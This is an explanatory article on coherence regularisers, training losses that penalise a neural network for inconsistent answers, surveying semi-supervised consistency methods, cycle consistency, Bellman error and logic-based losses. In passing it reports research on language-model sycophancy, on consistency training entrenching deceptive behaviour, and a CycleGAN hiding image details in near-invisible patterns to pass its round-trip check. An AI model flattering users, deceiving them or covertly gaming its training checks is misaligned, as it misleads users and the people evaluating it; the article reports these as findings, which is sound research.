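# Coherence regularisers: training losses that penalise a neural network for disagreeing with itself

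## What is a coherence regulariser?

A coherence regulariser is an extra term in a neural network's training loss. The term is large when the network's answers to related questions conflict, and lowest when they are consistent. For example, a language model might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and, in another conversation, put the chance of a dry day at 50%. These probabilities should add up to 100%, but their total is 120%, so the regulariser penalises the model. The penalty can be calculated without knowing whether it will rain.

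Most training relies on labels, which are known right answers. Labels cost money, and for some questions nobody has them. A coherence regulariser doesn't need labels, but a network can make its answers consistent with one another without making any of them more accurate.

### Losses, λ and pointwise training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss is a formula that measures how bad the network's output is as a single number, and training changes the parameters in small steps to lower that number. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

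A regulariser is a second term that favours some kinds of solution over others. The most familiar one penalises large parameter values, which tends to keep a network from memorising noise. A number written λ (lambda) sets the weight of the extra term:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect. As λ grows, training reduces the penalty further, but the network performs worse on the task.

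Ordinary task losses never compare two answers, which is the starting point of *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper urging developers to train language models for self-consistency. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, adds up a score for each example. Reinforcement learning adds up a reward for each answer the model produces. Both objectives are pointwise, meaning that every term in the sum concerns one input and one output. Suppose a model praises an essay when the user seems fond of it and criticises the same essay when the user seems not to be. Either review might be acceptable by itself, so the fault, which researchers call sycophancy, shows only when someone compares the two.

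Pointwise training can still produce coherent answers, because true answers are consistent with one another and a model that learned enough of them would be too. Pres and colleagues grant this but note that sycophancy and factual inconsistency persist even as developers run short of fresh text. Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes a case where more text would not help. Two authors each write half of a corpus. The first always asserts a certain claim and the second always denies it, and the first writes 70% of the formal passages but only 30% of the casual ones. A model that predicts this corpus perfectly will give the claim a 70% probability when the question is formal and 30% when it is casual. The next-word loss has no term that compares the two probabilities.

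One could reply that the model is rational to let style affect its answers, because style in the corpus is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this point about the corpus, but answers that a user's choice of style is not evidence of whether the claim is true. The model's inference about the corpus is correct, but it still gives the public two answers to the same question.

### The general form

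Pres and colleagues write the missing comparison as a consistency function, φ, which takes several inputs together with the model's outputs and scores the whole group. It combines a relation between inputs ("these prompts put the same question in different words") with a relation that should then hold between outputs ("these answers mean the same"). In its simplest version, φ is −1 when the inputs satisfy the first relation but the outputs break the second, and 0 otherwise, so unrelated questions are not penalised. Because a language model samples its answers, the relevant score is the average of φ over the answers it might give.

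There are three ways to impose φ. A hard constraint admits only models that satisfy the relation exactly. Gradient training copes badly with all-or-nothing conditions, so in practice people enforce them when the model is in use, by discarding answers that clash. A soft constraint is the coherence regulariser proper:

minimise: task loss + λ × average inconsistency

where inconsistency is φ with its sign reversed. If the inconsistency is a smooth function of the model's probabilities, ordinary gradient training can lower it directly. If it comes from a judge who reads both answers, developers can use φ as the reward in reinforcement learning. The remaining option, posterior regularisation, looks for the consistent pattern of answers nearest to what the model does now and pulls the model towards it. The usual shortcut is to sample answers, throw out the groups that clash, and fine-tune on the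 rest.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) uses the soft form. Each training batch contains every available wording of an example. The loss is the standard loss plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output distributions on different wordings. This divergence measures how far apart probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical.

Pres and colleagues argue that writing down φ is easier than finding right answers, because checking whether two answers agree is much easier than producing a good one. This seems correct for paraphrases and negations, but it is less obvious for two long pieces of advice whose conflict depends on facts the judge does not have.

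In their framework, φ can work at the instance level, where it compares answers to ordinary questions with each other, or at the meta level, where it compares answers with the model's descriptions of itself, such as "I would refuse this request but not that one" or "I get about 70% of maths questions right". Training at the meta level can change either the description or the behaviour to make the two match. Some meta-level checks do need labels, because testing a claim of 70% accuracy requires knowing which answers were right.

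### Four kinds of misfit

The simplest way for a model to disagree with itself is to change its answer when a question is reworded. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives an example from MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. Asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs) about one image, the model answered yes with almost complete certainty. Asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image, it answered no, giving yes a probability of about 35%. A loss that penalises this fault measures the distance between a model's outputs on two versions of an input, a design researchers had earlier used on image classifiers. This kind of agreement is called consistency, while coherence is the broader requirement that a set of answers jointly obey the rules of logic,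 probability or rational preference.

A model can judge a claim the same way however it is worded and still contradict itself, by accepting claims that cannot all be true or by accepting a premise and rejecting what follows from it. Pres and colleagues discuss a model that has just learned a new fact. The model should now reject every statement the fact rules out, but a pointwise update may teach it only the sentence that states the fact.

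Hess and Levine (2024) give the standard definition of coherence for probabilities: a list of credences, one for each event, is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced them all. In their weather example, the credences for "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the credence for "rainy". Suppose a model gives the first two 0.2 each and gives "rainy" 0.6. Any two of these numbers are compatible, but all three together are not, so a loss that compared answers only in pairs would miss the error. A bettor could profit from these credences whatever the weather, which suggests one way to measure how incoherent they are.

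Preferences are inconsistent when they form a circle, as when a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If such a model handles money, a trader could lead it round the circle and collect a little at each step, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) explain in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. The models they tested on investment choices had almost no circular preferences, though irrelevant features of the menu did change their choices. Unlike in the other cases, there is no fact to check preferences against, so when two aims conflict, no label could settle, even in principle, which option the model should have picked.

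These categories overlap. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) proposes label-free penalties for impossible probabilities and for choices that no stable preference could explain. He recommends giving the model each problem in several wordings, so that answers that change with the phrasing also count as violations.

"Coherence" has other technical meanings. In dictionary learning, which rebuilds signals from a small set of patterns, it measures how similar the patterns are to one another. In topic modelling, it measures how well the top words of a topic belong together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) uses the word in a closer but still different sense, for how compressible and jointly predictable a model's behaviour is across contexts.

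### Coherent, calibrated, true

The smallest useful example has two credences, one for a claim A and one for its negation, and this penalty:

(p(A) + p(not A) − 1)²

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used the penalty to train a small probe that reads a language model's internal activations, without changing the model. The table compares the penalty with the squared error on A, assuming A is false.

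| p(A) | p(not A) | Coherence penalty | Squared error on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first row costs anything. The fourth row, which is completely certain and completely wrong, gets the same perfect score as the last.

The penalty is equally steep in both credences, so it pushes 0.7 and 0.5 down by equal amounts, towards 0.6 and 0.4. If A is false, this makes the first credence more accurate and the second less accurate. How far they move depends on λ. If the task loss is the squared distance from 0.7 and 0.5, because the training text favours those values, then λ = 1 gives about 0.63 and 0.43, and λ = 10 gives about 0.605 and 0.405.

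Calibration, a separate property, is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so checking it requires outcomes. Andrews points out that a model can be calibrated on many events but incoherent, or coherent but badly calibrated. As an example of the first case, suppose it rains on 70 of 100 cloudy mornings and 30 of 100 clear ones. A forecaster gives rain a 70% chance on cloudy mornings and 30% on clear ones, but always gives a 50% chance that it will stay dry. All three figures match the observed frequencies, including the 50%, because 100 of the 200 days stay dry. But her probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 120% on cloudy mornings and 80% on clear ones, instead of 100%.

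A coherent forecast can still be inaccurate. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, which breaks no rule of probability. They also caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not reflect anything worth calling its beliefs.

Coherence also does not guarantee good conduct. Africa and Mani (2026) observe in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that a model can be consistently sycophantic or deceptive as well as consistently helpful. Andrews says of his own penalties that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and aims.

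### Trivial solutions and anchors

The easiest way for training to lower a coherence loss is often to make the model uninformative. Under the penalty above, a model can answer 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues anticipated this and added a second term, the square of the smaller of the two credences, which is 0.25 for the pair (0.5, 0.5) and zero for (1, 0). (Used alone, the second term would allow zero credence in both claims.) Together, the two terms force the probe to accept one claim and reject the other, but they do not determine which, because swapping every yes and no leaves the loss unchanged. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading of the probe's output was more accurate, though they also describe how one might choose between the readings without labels.

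A rewording penalty has a different escape. Sadanandan and Behzadan first trained MedGemma on a pure consistency loss, and it learned to say "Yes" to every question about every image. Its answers no longer depended on the wording, and its accuracy fell to chance. They then added a term for correct answers. On 158 questions about chest X-rays, the share of answers that flipped under rewording fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a drop small enough to be chance. (In their formula λ multiplies the accuracy term, so a larger λ there means less emphasis on consistency.)

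Such an addition is an anchor, the part of the loss that ties a model to known answers or to a reference model and so blocks the trivial solutions. The anchor has to be strong enough and apply to the right outputs. Dragonevskiy trained a small language model on a coherence penalty together with a task loss on known facts, and half the runs still collapsed. Some put every credence at 0.5, while others reached extreme credences that agreed with each other but no longer reflected the truth. Dragonevskiy fixed this by adding a term that scored the same claims the penalty compared, wherever their truth was known.

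An anchor doesn't have to use labels. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) describes a paraphrase loss used alongside the ordinary language-modelling loss, which is kept to preserve what the model could already do. Pres and colleagues suggest penalising drift from the original model. Either method should keep a model from answering "Yes" to everything, but neither trains it to drop an error it started with.

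Together, the task loss and the coherence penalty can use one label to correct two answers, which neither can do alone. Suppose A is labelled false, its negation has no label, and the model starts at 0.5 on both. The task loss alone pulls p(A) down to 0 and, in this two-number example, leaves p(not A) at 0.5. With the coherence penalty added, the only minimum is p(A) = 0 and p(not A) = 1, for any λ above zero. If the label were wrong, training would make both answers wrong.

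## What did consistency losses penalise before language models?

Long before they trained language models, researchers used consistency losses to learn more from limited labels, mostly in semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a small set of labelled examples and a much larger set of unlabelled ones. These losses mostly penalised a classifier for changing its answer when someone altered the input in a way that shouldn't matter.

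The idea goes back to co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed in 1998. Co-training needs two "views" of every example, each good enough to predict the label by itself. For a web page, one view could be the words on the page and the other the links that point to it. A separate classifier learns from each view, starting with the few labelled pages. Each classifier then labels the unlabelled pages it is most confident about, and both train on these pseudo-labels, which are labels that come from a model instead of a person. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) notes that the original analysis assumed the views were independent once the true label is fixed. In that case, a page whose wording misleads the first classifier is no more likely than other pages on its topic to mislead the second, so each classifier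 can correct the other's mistakes.

A photograph has no second view of this kind, so later methods made one by altering the picture. Their training loss penalised the network for giving different outputs for the two versions.

### From the Π-model to FixMatch

Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, described a simple version called the Π-model. It runs every image through the network twice, each time with a different random shift or flip and with dropout switching off a different random part of the network. The training loss adds the squared difference between the two sets of class probabilities, computed on all images, to the usual loss on labelled images. The weight on this penalty starts at zero and rises over the first 80 passes through the data. When it rose too fast, the network got stuck in a trivial solution that did not classify the images meaningfully.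 On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the Π-model used 4,000 of the 50,000 training labels and had an error rate of 12.36%, compared with 34.85% for training on the labelled images alone.

The second pass is as noisy as the first, so it makes a poor target. Laine and Aila's other method, temporal ensembling, compares the current prediction with a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image. This needs only one pass per image, and the error was slightly lower, at 12.16%. However, each average changes only once per pass through the whole dataset, which is slow when the dataset is large. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, averaged the network's weights instead. Their "teacher" is a second copy of the network, and its weights θ′ follow those of the "student", θ, after every training step:

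θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ

With α at 0.999, the teacher changes slowly and smooths out the student's fluctuations. On photographs of house numbers, 250 of them labelled, the error was 27.77% when training on the labelled photographs alone, 9.69% with the Π-model and 4.35% with Mean Teacher.

These methods also differ in which answer they correct. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one pass and 0.5 on the other. The Π-model trains both sides, so the penalty pulls both numbers towards 0.7. Temporal ensembling and Mean Teacher treat one answer as a constant target, which is called stopping the gradient. If the target is 0.9, the penalty only pulls the 0.5 upwards. This helps when the target is the more reliable answer, but hurts when it is wrong. Even with a stopped gradient, the network can still minimise the penalty by giving every image the same answer.

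*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) proposed looking for the small change to the input that alters the model's output most. The search needs no label, because it measures change from the model's current prediction. Their later paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), explains how to do this with little computation. The difference in output is at its minimum, zero, when the input is unchanged, so its slope there gives no direction to follow. The method therefore takes a tiny random step first and calculates the slope there. One such calculation was enough in practice. On handwritten digits with 100 labelled examples, the error was 6.81% with random changes and 1.36% with worst-case changes of the same size.

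*Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (UDA; Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) used much larger changes. It distorted images by altering properties such as colour, contrast and rotation, and paraphrased text by translating it from English to French and back. UDA also skips any unlabelled example on which the model's highest class probability is below a threshold. With 20 labelled film reviews, it reached an error rate of 4.20%, lower than the best earlier model trained on 25,000 labelled reviews, although the UDA network had already learned from large amounts of other text.

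Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined these ingredients in a simpler loss. FixMatch makes two versions of each unlabelled image u: a weak one, with a small shift and perhaps a flip, and a strong one, with heavy distortion. Let q be the model's class probabilities for the weak version. The total loss is

labelled loss + λ × average over u of [ 1(max q ≥ τ) × H(q̂, p(strong version of u)) ]

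Here q̂ is the most probable class under q, used as the pseudo-label. H is the cross-entropy, here the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that class on the strong version. The factor 1(max q ≥ τ) equals 1 when the highest probability reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Sohn and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and λ to 1 on CIFAR-10. If the model gives "cat" 0.97 on the weak version and 0.30 on the strong one, the image adds a loss of about 1.2. If the model gives "cat" only 0.90 on the weak version, the image adds nothing.

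FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40 labels, four per class. The same network trained on the labels alone, with the same distortions, reached about 58% and 35%. The 88.61% is an average, and accuracy with one fixed set of 40 labels ranged from 86.68% to 94.54% depending only on the random seed.

| Method | How the two versions differ | Distance penalised | Where gradients flow |
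|---|---|---|---|
| Π-model | Random noise, drawn twice | Squared difference | Both predictions |
| Temporal ensembling | Random noise; target averaged over earlier predictions | Squared difference | Current prediction only |
| Mean Teacher | Random noise; target from averaged weights | Squared difference | Student only |
| Virtual adversarial training | Worst-case small change to the input | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Altered version only; the method also ignores how the change depends on the weights |
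| UDA | Heavy distortion or back-translation | Cross-entropy | Altered version only |
| FixMatch | Weak against heavy distortion | Cross-entropy with a single class | Strong version only, since picking the top class passes no gradient |

### Why agreement can spread a correct label

These penalties help only if altered copies keep the true label and if chains of such alterations connect the members of each class.

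Xie and colleagues explain this with a graph. Every possible example is a point, and a line joins two points when an alteration can turn one into the other. If alterations never change the true label, lines only join points of the same class, so one label is enough to classify a whole connected group. A group with no label stays unclassified. Suppose there are ten groups of equal size, one per class. With 40 labels drawn at random, the chance that a new example falls in an unlabelled group is 0.9⁴⁰, about 1.5%. If the alterations are too weak and leave a hundred equal groups, the chance is 0.99⁴⁰, about 67%. This explains why strong alterations helped so much. When Sohn and colleagues replaced FixMatch's strong alterations with weak ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to chance.

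But heavier alterations are also more likely to change the label. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) reports that in one case, UDA with back-translation scored 7.5 points below ordinary supervised training on F1, a measure of classification accuracy. The task used scientific text, which the translation models had not been trained on. Replacing words at random, a cruder method, improved the score by 6 points. Mistranslation seems the most likely cause of the lower score, though the paper does not establish this.

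The graph argument treats every line as reliable. Wei and colleagues allow for some mistakes and give a condition under which agreement removes errors from pseudo-labels. Two inputs are neighbours if their sets of allowed alterations overlap. A class has the expansion property if every small enough group of its members has a neighbourhood at least c times the group's size. They also assume separation, meaning that an allowed alteration changes the true class for at most a small share μ of inputs.

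Now take a group of dogs that the pseudo-labels call wolves. By expansion, the group has many neighbours within the class of dogs, and most of these have the correct pseudo-label. A classifier that must treat neighbours alike has to choose one label for all of them, and it contradicts fewer pseudo-labels by choosing "dog". For a classifier that minimises a weighted sum of the pseudo-label loss and the consistency penalty, Wei and colleagues prove that

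new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

If the pseudo-labels are wrong for 10% of each class and c is 6, the new error is at most 4% plus 2.4μ. The theorem requires c to be above 3 and fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class to be wrong. A related theorem shows that training without labels can recover the classes but not their names, much as the probe of Burns and colleagues could separate true from false but could not identify which group was true.

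These conditions are hard to check on real data. Expansion concerns all the images that could exist, and the images in a finite training set are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for it in pictures from an image-generating network, and found that typical misclassified images had correctly classified neighbours. The theorem also describes the best possible solution to an idealised loss, which training may not find.

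### Confirmation bias

The argument fails when a whole island has the wrong pseudo-label. If every husky in the data is labelled a wolf, and no alteration leads from a husky to a correctly labelled dog, then consistency makes the mistake more uniform. Training on the mistake also makes the model more confident in it, so the mistake becomes harder to correct. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Tarvainen and Valpola described the risk for any network that generates its own targets. If the consistency penalty has too much weight, the network is penalised more for disagreeing with an old answer than for getting a label wrong, and it stops learning.

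Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured how much of this damage could be avoided. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, plain pseudo-labelling gave an error of 11.40%. Mixup, which makes the network less confident by training it on blends of two images and their labels, reduced the error to 7.16%. With 500 labels, mixup alone still left an error of 32.10%. A typical batch of 100 images then contained only one real label, so the pseudo-labels dominated the loss. They addressed this by putting a minimum number of labelled images in every batch, which gave the real labels more influence on the loss.

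FixMatch's confidence threshold is another defence. When Sohn and colleagues lowered it from 0.95 to 0.25, the share of wrong pseudo-labels among those accepted rose from 3.47% to 6.39%, and the test error rose from 4.84% to 6.40%. A threshold can only filter out mistakes that the model is unsure about, so it depends on calibration. It also can't make up for unrepresentative labelled examples at the start. In an experiment with one label per class, the most typical image of each class gave a median accuracy of 78%, while unusual images gave 10%, no better than guessing.

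Laine and Aila's results seem to conflict with this. They replaced half the labels on the house-number images with random ones, and temporal ensembling lost almost no accuracy. With 80% of the labels random, it still classified more than 90% of the images correctly. The theory of Wei and colleagues suggests why both findings can hold. Agreement averages out random errors because they are scattered among correct examples and don't favour any one wrong answer. It is less able to correct a model's own errors, which tend to cluster on similar inputs that the model gets wrong in the same way.

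### Unlabelled data from the wrong classes

Researchers usually created the benchmarks' unlabelled sets by deleting labels from a labelled dataset, so every unlabelled image belonged to one of the known classes. This made the problem easier than it usually is. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, dropped this assumption. They trained networks to tell apart the six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10, with 400 labels for each, took the unlabelled images from four classes, and varied how many of those four were animals. When the overlap was low, adding the unlabelled images could make the classifier worse than using none. A truck has no correct label in a six-animal problem, so any confident pseudo-label for it is wrong. Oliver and colleagues did not retune the methods for the mismatched data and say that doing so might narrow the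 gap.

Mismatched data can also help. Laine and Aila added 500,000 random images to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, and the error fell from 26.3% to 23.6%, although most of the added images belonged to none of the classes. They had labels for all 50,000 original images, which probably constrained the classifier much more than a small labelled set would. *RealMix* (2019), which introduces a method designed for mismatched data, also reports an improvement over training on labels alone. The risk of the harm Oliver and colleagues found therefore depends on the method and the amount of labelled data.

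Oliver and colleagues also found that the label-only network improved a great deal when they tuned it as much as its rivals, a result that may have mattered more in practice than their first. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Laine and Aila had reported that the Π-model cut error from 34.85% to 12.36%; Oliver and colleagues, using a different network, found a drop from 20.26% to 16.37%. A network first trained on ImageNet, a separate labelled collection, reached 12.09% with no unlabelled data, while the best semi-supervised method they tested reached 13.13%. FixMatch later did far better. But *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in large pretrained vision models, where fine-tuning on a few labelled images per class often matches or beats semi-supervised training. It also finds that the pseudo-labels from such a fine-tuned model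 are still useful.

Developers still use pseudo-labels and stopped gradients to train language models. Africa and Mani describe how several developers sample many answers from a model, select some and train on them. Bias-augmented consistency training, like FixMatch, uses the model's answer to a clean input as the training target for an altered version of that input. Researchers have also used pseudo-labels to try to train language models without any human labels.

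### Cycle consistency and the Bellman error

All the losses so far require an answer to stay the same. Others require answers to differ in a particular way, and two of these show how a network can meet that requirement and still be wrong.

Cycle consistency comes from image translation, for example turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras when nobody has matching pairs. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, trained one network, G, to translate in one direction and another, F, to translate back. The penalty is the difference between the original and the result of the round trip:

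|F(G(x)) − x| + |G(F(y)) − y|

Additional networks test whether each translation looks like a real member of the target set. Without them, G and F could both return their input unchanged and the consistency loss would be zero.

The round trip tests only whether F undoes G. Suppose G turns street photographs into colour-coded maps but swaps the colours for trees and buildings. If F swaps them back, every photograph comes back intact. Zhu and colleagues saw their system sometimes confuse trees and buildings like this, and suggested that fixing it might take some supervision about what the images mean. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reported a subtler failure. A network that turned aerial photographs into street maps encoded details of the photograph in the map as a nearly invisible pattern. The network that turned maps back into photographs used this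 pattern to restore details that the visible map did not contain.

The Bellman error belongs to reinforcement learning. The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. If the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the values should satisfy

V(s) = r + γV(s′)

where γ, a number just below 1, is the discount on later rewards. (When the next state is partly random, the right-hand side is an average.) The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides. Many algorithms reduce it with a stopped gradient, treating the estimate for s′ as a fixed target for the estimate for s.

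This penalty is tied to outside data more closely than most, because it includes the rewards the agent observed. If the equation holds exactly everywhere, the values are correct. But *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) showed that a low Bellman error is weak evidence of accurate values, because errors on the two sides of the equation can cancel. For example, suppose γ is 0.99 and a model overestimates the value of every state by 100. Its Bellman error is 100 − 0.99 × 100, or 1. A second model, whose estimates are alternately 1 too high and 1 too low along the agent's path, is a hundred times more accurate, but its Bellman error is 1.99, about twice as large.

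With limited data, the error can even be zero for wrong values. Suppose the data contain a single unrewarded step from A to B and nothing about what happens after B. The equation requires only that V(A) be 0.99 times V(B). Values of 0.99 and 1 satisfy it, and so do 990 and 1,000, even if no reward ever follows.

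## How is a contradiction turned into a loss?

The Bellman equation relates numbers, so it is easy to measure how far a model departs from it. Logical rules are harder to turn into a loss. A model that says an albatross is a bird but not an animal breaks the rule that every bird is an animal. A small change to its parameters will usually leave both answers unchanged, so a penalty that counted broken rules would not change either, and training would have no gradient to follow. Researchers therefore apply the rule to the model's probabilities instead of its final answers, so that the penalty shrinks a little whenever the probabilities move closer to satisfying it.

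### The semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed a conversion that works for any rule made of "and", "or" and "not". Treat each of the model's probabilities as a biased coin, and toss all the coins independently. The result is a list of true and false answers, which either obeys the rule or doesn't. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it does:

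semantic loss = −ln (total probability of all the true/false lists that obey the rule)

Suppose the rule is "A implies B" and a model gives p(A) = 0.9 and p(B) = 0.4. The rule is broken only when A is true and B is false, which has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The rule therefore holds with probability 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, and the loss is −ln 0.46, about 0.78.

Xu and colleagues derived this formula from a set of axioms. Under these axioms, making a rule stricter must never lower the loss, and outputs that are certain and obey the rule must have zero loss. If the rule is a single claim, such as "A is true", the loss must be the ordinary loss for a label. With a few more axioms, including one that assumes the independent coin tosses, only this formula satisfies them all, up to a constant factor.

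Adding up the lists one by one soon becomes impractical, because 30 claims can be true or false in over a billion combinations. Xu and colleagues instead convert each rule once into a network of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts of the sum. For some rules, even this network is too large to build.

### Doubting A or accepting B

The model in the example can reduce its loss by raising p(B) or lowering p(A). Raising p(B) to 0.67 would bring the loss down to 0.36, and so would lowering p(A) to 0.5. At the starting point, the loss is 1.5 times as steep in p(B) as in p(A), so training pushes p(B) up more strongly than it pushes p(A) down. If p(B) were 0.1, the two pushes would be equal. Training pushes p(A) down even if A is true, because the rule doesn't specify which belief is wrong.

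*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024) deals with this by adding known facts to the rule. If A is known to be true, the rule becomes "A, and A implies B". Only the list with both claims true obeys this rule, so the loss is −ln (0.9 × 0.4), about 1.02. Lowering the probability of A now increases the loss. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, this is the same loss as training on A and B as two separate true labels, with B's label derived from A's by the rule.

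The semantic loss also pushes the model towards certainty. Suppose p(A) and p(B) are both 0.5. These credences are consistent with "A implies B", which only requires p(A) to be no higher than p(B), because A and B could always be true or false together. But the loss treats A and B as independent, which gives a 0.25 probability that A is true and B is false, so the loss is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29. It reaches zero only when p(A) is 0 or p(B) is 1, so it penalises a model even when the model has good reason to be unsure of both claims.

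This is useful in image classification, where every image belongs to some class. Xu and colleagues applied the rule "exactly one class is true" to unlabelled images of handwritten digits. With 100 labelled examples, accuracy rose from 78.46% to 98.38%. A simpler penalty on uncertain predictions reached 96.27%, so most of the gain seems to come from making predictions more confident. For a claim and its negation, the same rule gives a loss of 0.69 when both credences are 0.5, so the second term that Burns and colleagues added to their probe is unnecessary here.

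Xu and colleagues also tried rules that are hard for a network to learn from examples alone. One network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a small grid, and the rule required its marks to form some path between those points. Adding the rule raised the share of outputs that were valid paths from 7% to 70% and the share that were entirely correct from 6% to 29%, so most of the valid paths were still wrong. Accuracy on individual steps fell slightly, from 86% to 83%.

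### Fuzzy logic and DL2

An older approach uses fuzzy logic, which replaces "and", "or" and "implies" with arithmetic on numbers between 0 and 1. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) multiply probabilities for "and" and use the smaller of 1 and p(B)/p(A) for "A implies B". The loss is again the negative logarithm of the result. *DL2*, by Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), handles rules about numbers, such as "x is at most y". The penalty for a broken comparison is the amount by which it fails. The system adds penalties for "and" and multiplies them for "or", so satisfying one option of an "or" makes its penalty zero. The total penalty is zero exactly when the rule holds.

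The table applies these losses to "A implies B", with a for p(A) and b for p(B).

| Loss | Formula | a = 0.9, b = 0.4 | a = 0.5, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | −ln(1 − a(1 − b)) | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Fuzzy logic, Reichenbach implication | a(1 − b) | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Fuzzy logic of Li and colleagues | max(0, ln a − ln b) | 0.81 | 0 |
| Fuzzy logic, Łukasiewicz implication | max(0, a − b) | 0.50 | 0 |
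| DL2, with the rule written as a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) | 0.50 | 0 |

The last three losses are zero exactly when the two credences are coherent, so they don't penalise uncertainty itself. All five losses still fall when the model lowers its credence in A.

For longer rules, fuzzy losses, unlike the semantic loss, depend on how the rule is written. "A" and "A and A" mean the same, but if "and" is multiplication and p(A) is 0.5, the first has a truth value of 0.5 and the second 0.25. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of "exactly one class is true". One had the same value whatever the network's output, and the other varied by less than 0.01, too little to learn from. Some fuzzy operators also have flat regions. The Łukasiewicz "and" is max(0, a + b − 1), so when a and b are both 0.2, it is zero and a small change to either leaves it at zero. Fischer and colleagues point out that training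 that starts there can't make progress, even though the rule is far from satisfied.

Researchers disagree about which fuzzy operators are best. *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (2021) ranks them by whether statements that are always true keep a truth value of 1. When p(A) is 0.5, the Reichenbach implication gives "A implies A" a value of only 0.75, while the ratio p(B)/p(A) gives it 1. The paper recommends a version of product logic, the family that Li and colleagues use. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) found that the ratio did badly in practice, perhaps because it becomes unstable when p(A) is close to zero. They used the ratio itself, while Li and colleagues use its logarithm. Their rules for CIFAR-10 were about similarity. For example, if the network gives an image at least a 10% chance of being a car,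 it should rate "truck" at least as likely as "dog". Without any logic in its training, the network was 79.1% accurate and satisfied the rules 48.7% of the time. The ratio raised rule satisfaction to 88.7% but cut accuracy to 74.8%, while the Reichenbach implication raised rule satisfaction to 80.5% and left accuracy unchanged.

Even this comparison is uncertain, because the results depended heavily on λ. Flinkow and colleagues tried 15 values for every combination of rule and logic, and found that a bad choice of λ could make a good operator look worse than a poor one. Performance rose and fell irregularly as λ grew, and the best value for long training runs couldn't be predicted from short ones. They thought such a search would take too much computation for real applications.

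### Rules for sentences

Li and colleagues tested their loss on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. If P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z. The classifier they tested was built on BERT, an early language model, and scored about 90% on a standard test. In about 46% of the cases where it predicted that P entails H and H contradicts Z, it did not predict that P contradicts Z. It also often predicted that P contradicts H but not that H contradicts P.

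Training continued on labelled pairs and unlabelled photo captions, with a penalty for breaking these rules on the captions. With all the labels available, the share of caption pairs that broke the symmetry rule fell from 19.3% to 1.1%, and the violation rate for the rules about three sentences fell from 4.5% to 0.6%. Accuracy on the labelled tests barely changed.

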